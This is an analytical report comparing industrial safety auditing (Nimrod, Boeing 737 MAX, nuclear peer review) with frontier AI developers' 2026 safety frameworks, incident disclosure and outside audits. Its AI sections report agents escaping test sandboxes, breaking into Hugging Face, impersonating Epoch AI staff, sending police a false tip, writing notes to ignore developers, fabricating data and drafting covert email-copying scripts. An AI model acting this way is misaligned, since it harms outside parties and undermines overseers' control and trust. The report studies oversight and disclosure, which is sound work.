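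The Nimrod's fault was a very hot air duct close to fuel pipes, where leaking or overflowing fuel could catch fire. Engineers had to assess that part of the aircraft for the safety case, but underestimated the danger. Haddon-Cave's review found that BAE Systems, the manufacturer, presented the work as complete with about 40 per cent of the hazards still open, and did not make this clear to the Ministry of Defence. The Ministry had hired QinetiQ as an independent adviser, but QinetiQ's staff supported the safety case without properly checking it. QinetiQ didn't depend on BAE for its fee, but this independence was not enough to overcome the general assumption that the Nimrod was safe.

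The Boeing 737 MAX had software that pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated the nose was too high. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and pilots did not know it existed. Faulty readings led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to approve the design, but delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of those who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

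Delegation was only part of the problem. During development, Boeing changed the software so that it could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. According to the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but the engineers responsible for certification did not. Those engineers had accepted an assessment of the earlier, less powerful version. Approving an aircraft design differs from auditing a company's management, but in both cases the assessor depends on the company to reveal what has changed since the last assessment.

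In these four cases the documents existed, and in at least two somebody had written down an important fault. Better trained auditors might have helped with the Nimrod's duct, but they would probably have made little difference to Piper Alpha's fire pumps, because the platform's managers had already read the recommendation about them.

### American nuclear power

Defenders of auditing point to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the nuclear operators' own body, which the legal scholar Joseph Rees studied in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another accident like Three Mile Island, at any plant, could close them all. Each company therefore had a strong reason to care how the others ran their reactors, even though it had no power over them.

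INPO sends a team, which includes staff from other plants, to spend about two weeks watching control-room crews and maintenance work as well as reading records. INPO then gives the plant an overall grade. It tells company heads how the plants compare at their annual meeting, so those with poorly run plants have to face their peers. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums. An operator can't look for a more lenient assessor because there is only one.

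Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after it learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the board of the plant's owner that top management was at fault, and the company's most senior executives left. The case supports Rees's view that INPO's influence depended partly on a regulator that could close a plant.

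During the 1980s, unplanned automatic shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven a year per reactor to fewer than two. These shutdowns happen often enough to measure and usually follow a fault in equipment or operation. It is unclear how much of the fall was due to INPO, because the regulator tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and every American operator joined INPO, leaving no comparison group. INPO can miss a severe hazard. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving about a centimetre of lining to hold the pressure. The acid had been leaking for years, but neither INPO nor the regulator had discovered the hole.

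### Conditions for a useful audit

The best-supported condition for an audit to find faults is that the organisation being audited cannot replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes. When plants in Gujarat lost the power to choose their auditors, the auditors reported more truthfully. INPO's members fund it through fees, but it can still give one of them a bad grade because no single plant can take its money elsewhere. This suggests that who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays, although the Gujarat experiment changed both at once.

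Someone also has to check the auditors' work by repeating some of it without warning them first. In Gujarat, repeating a fifth of the readings was enough. For a safety management system, a second team could repeat a sample of valve tests or interviews, but could check little of the auditor's overall judgement. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that their reforms cost about $1,300 a plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, a figure that rests mostly on assumptions about how much harm pollution does. A similar check at a refinery would cost far more, but the harm it could help prevent, such as an explosion, would also be far greater.

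The case for auditors watching work as well as reading documents is strong in principle, but the evidence for it is weaker and comes mainly from accident reports and a few case studies. California's inspectors and INPO's teams both watch what people do, but neither has compared this with reading documents alone.

Several cases suggest that consequences matter. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because the Board punished them most severely. Short and Toffel found that promises worked better where regulators inspected heavily, and Peach Bottom's owner changed its management only after the regulator closed the plant. Certificates that are never withdrawn put little of this pressure on companies, which was the weakness of Responsible Care. Piper Alpha and Texas City also show that someone must have the authority and money to correct each serious fault by a fixed date, and that auditors must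 return to check whether the repair works.

It is less clear who should see the results. INPO keeps its grades confidential, and its defenders argue that this lets staff speak more freely. Its findings still reach people who can act on them, including rival chief executives, the insurer and, in serious cases, the regulator. A confidential report that goes only to the plant's managers works only if they choose to act on it. Publishing every finding might make staff hide faults, as a zero-harm target can. Instead, a regulator could receive the full report while the public sees a list of serious faults and the company's deadlines for fixing them.

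## What AI developers have promised and what became of it

Auditors can check a company only against something it has promised or the law requires. Frontier AI developers have made many promises, but none appears to have declared a goal of zero harm or zero incidents. Their stated aims are much broader. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* begins with the company's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. BP's goal of "no accidents, no harm to people" was easier to measure, because a refinery could count accidents and injuries.

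OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have compared AI safeguards to road safety without setting a goal of zero harm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), they wrote that better roads, seat belts and traffic laws made driving safe enough for widespread use. They want society to be able to withstand and recover from disruption caused by AI, which assumes that some will happen. They also spread responsibility across society, whereas Sweden made its road designers and operators ultimately responsible for deaths.

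A general promise of zero harm would also be broken almost immediately, because so many people use these products. By November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harmed children and gave adults dangerous medical advice, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### One threshold from test to consequence

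Developers mostly make conditional promises. Their frontier safety frameworks set a threshold for each dangerous capability and commit the developer to certain actions if a model reaches it. OpenAI's framework covers cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop a system. It also includes a step in which OpenAI decides whether a risk is acceptable, which a zero-harm target, taken literally, does not have.

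A threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy of the developer Anthropic led it to strengthen protections for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. The policy required stronger protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. In one test, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. Anthropic could not say that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could not rule it out either, so it released Opus 4 with the stronger protections. These included filters to block answers about such weapons and tighter security against theft of the model.

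A promise to act on test results avoids the main problem with counting major accidents, because Anthropic could respond to a result without waiting for an attack, as a chemical plant responds to a stuck relief valve. But Anthropic set the threshold, ran the test and judged the result, so outsiders had to trust it at each stage.

Some frameworks promise much less than others. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to limit extreme risks from AI, published grades that eight experts had given to developers. OpenAI and Anthropic received the highest, a C+, while Meta and xAI each received a D, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A safety report card ranks AI company efforts to protect humanity* (2025). The institute found that Meta and xAI had frameworks but no commitments on monitoring and controlling their models. OpenAI replied that it tests its models rigorously,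 internally and with independent experts, and Google DeepMind cited its own framework. The finding about Meta and xAI is more useful than the grades because anyone can check it against the companies' published documents, while the grades depend heavily on the experts' judgement.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

From 2023, Anthropic's policy also contained a more demanding promise to pause training more powerful models if the company could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

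Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace, and the world may be less safe. Critics objected that a promise to pause matters most when competitors are close, which is when Anthropic no longer has to keep it. Anthropic's argument has some force, since one company's pause doesn't stop its rivals. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, nobody pauses. Anthropic's pledge is also easier to keep because it binds the company only while it has a comfortable lead.

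Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause after less than two and a half years, without needing any outsider's agreement. This broke no rule, because the policy had always allowed amendments. OpenAI's framework also has an update procedure.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since asked for rules that would bind every developer. In September 2026 he called for mandatory independent audits and for slower capability gains until safety research catches up, according to AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, a newsletter article sceptical of much of the alarm about AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, another newsletter, describes a second essay in which Amodei set out what AI legislation should include. These proposals don't restore the pledge Anthropic dropped, but they are consistent with its reason for dropping it.

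### OpenAI's pauses and the release it called off

After its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In late September, after another model had escaped its test environment, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* reports.

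On 28 September OpenAI also called off the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns. The model was much better at completing tasks, but it also took actions it wasn't authorized to take. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a safety standard overriding a developer's release plans.

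The setback to OpenAI was limited. AI Central reports that OpenAI's existing products kept running, and quotes its research chief, Mark Chen, as saying the company would not "shoot ourselves in the foot and take ourselves far off the frontier". By 19 November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. So the standard kept a new flagship off the market for about seven weeks.

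It is also unclear how much of this restraint came from OpenAI's own standards. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, reported that two employees had warned executives months before the July attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees said no extra safeguards followed. The employees were anonymous, but the reporters had seen the messages.

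OpenAI kept to its schedule before the attack and dropped it afterwards, by which time 15 states had told it to preserve evidence. This fits Short and Toffel's finding that companies more often keep their promises to police themselves when regulators watch them closely. OpenAI may also have learned from the attack that the risk was greater than it had thought.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The signatories have therefore promised a process, as the members of Responsible Care did.

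The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. The chemical industry's association at least had a policy of expelling members from Responsible Care, though it never expelled one. Koch (2026), who works with AI whistleblowers, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's dismissal of safety staff that autumn exposed the risks of this approach.

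### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

Most of the incidents behind these decisions involved AI agents, models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out a task over many steps. In July OpenAI tested how well its models could attack computer systems, using a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out, then used stolen credentials and further flaws to enter the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's investigators believe the models were looking for the answers to the test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

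Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July, as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports, and announced two days later that its models were responsible. Its account expanded as it investigated. The July disclosure concerned tests of two models, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in late August, refers to several models and reports that they also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

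The table gives four other cases. The dates come mainly from the Associated Press timeline, ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור* and TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude broke into outside systems | January | Anthropic, in August | September |
| Agents tried to hack Canada's national archives website | 28 May and 9 June | Transluce, a research lab | 28 September |
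| Claude sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | Anthropic, on 28 September | Police on 7 October, the public on 9 October |
| Agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation | 20 October | Epoch AI, and the company running the test | Epoch AI within a day, the public in November |

Anthropic's first review of its records did not find the January break-in, so if it had then announced that no further incidents had occurred, it would have been wrong. Philadelphia officials criticised the 81-day delay before Anthropic told the police. But Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of those days, so faster reporting rules would have helped much less than better monitoring.

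Outsiders found some incidents that a developer had not made public. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a long-dormant German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Transluce's *Incident Investigations* now publishes agent activity that the lab and its volunteers find on the public internet. Identifying who is responsible is often harder than finding the activity. Transluce thought the Canadian attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but couldn't confidently attribute them.

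Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, examined 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the cause. The true median is probably longer, because the sample leaves out incidents that nobody has disclosed yet. Altman attributes OpenAI's slow disclosure to the need to search enormous logs and work with the organisations affected, which is a reasonable explanation for a complicated break-in.

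### Twenty-seven incidents, 80, or tens of thousands

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents by then. It adds that OpenAI itself reported the 80-plus cases to the state, and that many may have involved no attack on anyone.

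The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up. Bonta blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. Other developers have had similar incidents, but this doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI told the state about many more incidents than it told the public about. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

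California wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two main defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). In that case, the court's orders would matter much more to OpenAI than the penalties, though a different way of counting violations could make the sum far larger.

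In September, Axios had reported a much larger number, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). Axios said OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models got round monitors or other safeguards. Most are not public, and none of those is known to have caused tangible harm. Many come from tests in which the company deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. In one set of Anthropic's tests, where the task was impossible without escaping the sandbox, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 per cent of runs. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts, and running half as many tests would halve that number without making the model any safer.

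A public count of incidents would therefore depend on how many a developer disclosed, much as an injury rate depends on how many injuries workers report. If the complaint is right, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of the cases it knew of (27/80). If OpenAI halved the true number of cases the next year and disclosed them all, the public count would still rise from 27 to 40.

The definition of an incident would also matter. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The reports go to regulators, not the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits none of these categories neatly. A company that used only the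 code's definitions could leave the wiki out of its incident count.

### What a zero goal could do to disclosure

In September OpenAI opened a channel for any employee to flag a suspected incident. Its safety and alignment teams then sort the cases, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations can take longer.

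OpenAI announced the channel along with six incidents, most of which did no obvious harm. One model wrote instructions in its own notes to ignore messages from developers. Another couldn't find some earnings data, so it made the figures up. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them, which would count as a near miss in a factory.

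If the goal were zero incidents, each of these disclosures would count as a failure. The teams that sort the cases could protect the record by deciding that a model's odd behaviour was not an incident, or by classing a simple case as a larger investigation. Employees might not report an incident if they knew the report would end an incident-free period. No AI developer has tried such a goal, so this prediction is based on evidence from other industries, which is strongest for targets tied to pay or blame.

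Some of OpenAI's staff may already be reluctant to speak. By early October the company had fired three safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts as they used to. The three had just lost their jobs and so were not neutral, and there are conflicting accounts of why OpenAI dismissed them. But a reporting channel works only if people trust it. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their incidents.

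The Epoch AI case suggests that a zero goal might also discourage testing. In October, Trajectory Labs, a small AI safety company, told about 40 agents to find the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and never to give up. Trajectory Labs identified the agents' model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Epoch AI did not verify this. The agents sent 36,411 requests to Epoch AI's website in three hours, and some posed as Epoch AI employees. Trajectory Labs discovered this by reading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch AI the next morning. The two organisations then moved the test to a copy of the site, but some agents still got back to the real one.

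Both organisations then published accounts of what had happened. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs admitted that it had not asked Epoch AI's permission in advance and had lacked sufficient safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware France's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. Trajectory Labs had suspended all its tests on 2 November, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*.

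Epoch AI had noticed the traffic, so Trajectory Labs could hardly have kept the October episode secret. But it could easily have avoided the problem by never giving the agents an impossible task, or by not reading their transcripts. A developer that had promised zero incidents would have a reason to prefer less demanding tests and less thorough reviews, and would learn less about how its models behave under pressure. It would also have to decide whose record such an incident counts against, since Google made the model, Trajectory Labs ran the test, and neither meant the agents to attack anyone.

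### A zero goal for unauthorised access

A developer could avoid much of this trouble with a narrower goal, such as promising that its agents will never gain unauthorised access to anyone else's systems. Breaking into computers is generally illegal, so a target of ten break-ins a year would be absurd. The argument that any target above zero accepts some harm is more convincing here than for workplace injuries such as sprained wrists. Attempts that a sandbox stops, odd behaviour in training and scripts that never run would not count against the goal, so employees could report them without the developer missing its target.

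The developer would also have less control over the count of break-ins, because the owners of the affected systems have their own logs. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI did, and Epoch AI saw the October traffic as it happened. The count would be more like road deaths than the injuries in a company's own log. Some break-ins would still go unnoticed, and for others nobody would be able to tell whose agents were responsible.

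Developers can also do a lot to prevent unauthorised access. Trajectory Labs now recommends strictly isolated environments even for tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Suppose a developer makes 300,000 runs a year with internet access, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in a break-in. It should expect three break-ins a year, and if the runs are independent, its chance of a year with none is only about 5 per cent (e^−3). To raise that chance to 95 per cent by improving the model alone, it would have to cut the risk to about 1 in 6 million per run. Disconnecting every run that doesn't need the internet is much easier. Isolation can fail as well, and one flaw may release many agents together; California says about 700 took part in the July attack.

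Companies would still argue about what counts as access. OpenAI said that its agents' unexpected interactions with several US government websites, which it disclosed in September, were not breaches. It may be right, but a target of zero would give every developer a stronger motive to define access in its own favour. Someone other than the developers should therefore write the definition before the next incident.

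A developer would also need a measure that responds sooner than the number of break-ins. On 20 September an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until people intervened. A developer could publish both its count of break-ins and the share of escapes that its systems stop automatically within a minute, as Sweden publishes both road deaths and traffic speeds.

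## Outside audit of AI developers' safety management

If a developer published the share of escapes that its systems stop automatically, an outsider would have to check the figure, which would require access to the company's logs and a written standard to compare them with. In late 2026 two developers began letting outsiders see much more, but the standards are still thin.

### Standards an auditor could use

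ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for managing artificial intelligence, is the nearest equivalent of ISO 45001 and follows the same plan-do-check-act cycle. A company must write an AI policy, assess the risks of its AI systems and choose controls for them. It must then compare its choices with the 38 controls in an annex and justify any it has left out. It must also consider how its systems could affect individuals and society, audit itself, hold management reviews and correct faults.

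Like ISO 45001, the standard sets no required level of safety. An auditor could confirm that a developer had assessed whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon, but she couldn't use the standard to decide how much help is too much.

Amazon's cloud business obtained a certificate in November 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025, and Microsoft has one for its 365 Copilot assistant. As with a chemical plant's certificate, readers need to check the scope. A certificate for a product may not cover the training of a model that nobody outside the company has seen. This matters because several of the 2026 incidents happened during training or testing.

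The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Its safety and security chapter requires developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, test each model, and send a report on it to the European Commission's AI Office. At least once a year they must also assess whether the framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

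The code requires independent outsiders, as well as the developer's own staff, to evaluate a model. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Under the code, evaluators should have appropriate access, but it does not define what that means in practice. The outside check mainly covers models, and a developer can keep the yearly review of its framework internal.

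An auditor could also hold a developer to its own frontier safety framework. Researchers at Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative compared these frameworks with general risk-management standards and treated the two as complementary, which is reasonable because each covers much of what the other lacks. The frameworks name particular dangers, such as help with cyber attacks, and the test results that should trigger a response. But they concentrate on a few severe risks and often leave it unclear who will check that the response happened. General standards require a company to consider all its risks, assign responsibility and review the results, but contain no tests or thresholds for a frontier model. An auditor using only a general standard might therefore pass a well-documented process that tests for the wrong things, while one using only a framework could find that the company had passed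 its own tests and learn little about how it makes decisions.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require them to hire an auditor, so a developer that uses few outsiders can apparently comply by disclosing that. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

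New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, is similar and doesn't require an independent audit either. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Both laws still help auditors, because a published framework that the company must follow gives them something to check. A false statement about the framework may also break the law, whereas a company that breaks a purely voluntary pledge mainly risks embarrassment.

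Illinois's SB 315 goes further by providing for annual independent audits from 2028. Annual audits suit slow-changing matters, such as who can stop a release, better than they suit models, which can change between audits. OpenAI, for example, replaced a flagship model it had shelved with a successor in about seven weeks.

Two California bills deal with the auditors themselves. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits, giving developers a strong reason to seek certification but also a reason to look for a lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct by auditors. Neither bill, as introduced, would have required a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

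### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for such audits. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts depend on deep and secure access to non-public information. By this definition, even a good test of a chatbot through its public website is not an audit.

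The proposal grades audits by how much an outsider has to take on trust.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors use | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Access to one system, some internal documents, the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months | Samples of logs, records of decisions, interviews across the company, repeats of its tests | Faults outside the sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
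| 3: high | Several years | Full access to all models, decisions and relevant internal messages | Deception that tampers with the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on computer chips, unannounced inspections by several teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At the first level, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyber attack. At the second, she might report that she had repeated the company's own tests and that the company had followed its release procedure. A regulator or insurer can't reach the second conclusion by testing the product, because it is about management.

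Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. For example, an auditor may test the public model while staff use a riskier one internally. A finding can also go out of date if the company gives the same model a new tool or relaxes a filter. Two components that are each safe alone may be dangerous together. A company may also protect its public service well but leave the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, exposed to theft. A thief could then run the model without the company's filters.

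Cost estimates are very uncertain, but a first-level audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small for companies of this size, so secrecy and a shortage of skilled auditors are probably greater obstacles than cost.

The proposal places best practice as of December 2025 at the first level. Most evaluators then had no more access than any customer. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, carried out one of the first audits to reach that level. In October 2025 it assessed Anthropic's report on the risk that one of Anthropic's models would sabotage the company's work. METR saw the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review of it, sent written questions and interviewed key employees. It acknowledged that its methods would not have worked if a developer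 had been trying to game the review.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought the second would be feasible by mid-2026 and the third might be feasible by early 2027 with enough investment. They consider the fourth infeasible today.

Several of the proposal's 48 contributors work for organisations that would carry out these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the work well, but they stand to gain if developers have to buy more of it, which is a reason for caution about how much auditing they recommend. Their financial interest matters less for their account of what each level can miss, because admitting those limits works against it.

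### Auditors inside the company

Outside auditors visit only from time to time, while a developer may change its models every week. An internal audit function could fill some of the gap between visits. In large companies, this is a team of employees who check whether risk management works and report to the board instead of to the managers they examine. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued in 2023 that frontier developers need one. Such a team could find controls that don't work, give directors a more accurate view of the risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers.

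A more detailed design for the function followed in December 2025. The main choices are whom the team reports to, what it may see, and whether it employs its own AI specialists or brings them in from outside. A team that reported to the head of research would have to criticise the person who decides its budget. A team with no specialists could check that somebody had signed a test report but would struggle to judge the test. One workable arrangement is a small permanent staff that reports to a board committee and hires outside experts for technical questions.

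The EU's code already has a similar requirement. Each signatory must assign someone, such as a head of internal audit, to assure the board that the signatory's risk management is adequate.

OpenAI's executives set aside warnings about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack, and internal auditors could have taken those warnings to the board. But BP relied largely on its own staff to audit its refineries, and the same faults kept recurring. An internal audit team makes it harder for executives to keep a problem from the board, but the board can still do nothing, and the public has no way to know.

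### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work there. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture.

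Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains. The team can't share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. The worry about leaks is understandable, since METR's *Updates* lists two security incidents at METR in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

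METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to redact information in narrow categories fixed beforehand, but METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. Because METR can report on practices, it can examine management. It could ask, for instance, why Anthropic took nine days after discovering Claude's false tip to tell the Philadelphia police about it.

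These terms resulted from bargaining. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and needs approval to publish. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, will test models and their safeguards. Evaluators in a middle tier will be able to publish without approval but will see less than METR does.

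Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fails on who chooses the examiner, the point that mattered most in Gujarat. Anthropic chose METR and can decline to invite it back, while a bank can't choose its examiner.

METR depends less on Anthropic for money than Accenture does. It is funded by donations, and raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR's *Featured Research* says that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free access to their models and the computing needed to use them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.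 A consultancy with that much at stake in one client's programme will find it harder to publish bad news than a nonprofit that charges nothing.

### What METR found, and what Anthropic removed

In an earlier project with such access, METR spent about 11 weeks from mid-August analysing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

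METR also checked Anthropic's judgement about one of its own thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Most of the developers' promises depend on such thresholds, so the most important thing for an outsider to check, and be able to dispute, is whether a model has reached one.

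Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his argument that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a good one if faster progress is the danger. It also favours the company, and an outsider can't tell which reason decided a particular redaction. METR at least had the right to disclose how much was missing, whereas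 ISO 45001 certifiers don't offer a plant's neighbours that information.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Altman matched Amodei's promise in September and pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked these agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord.

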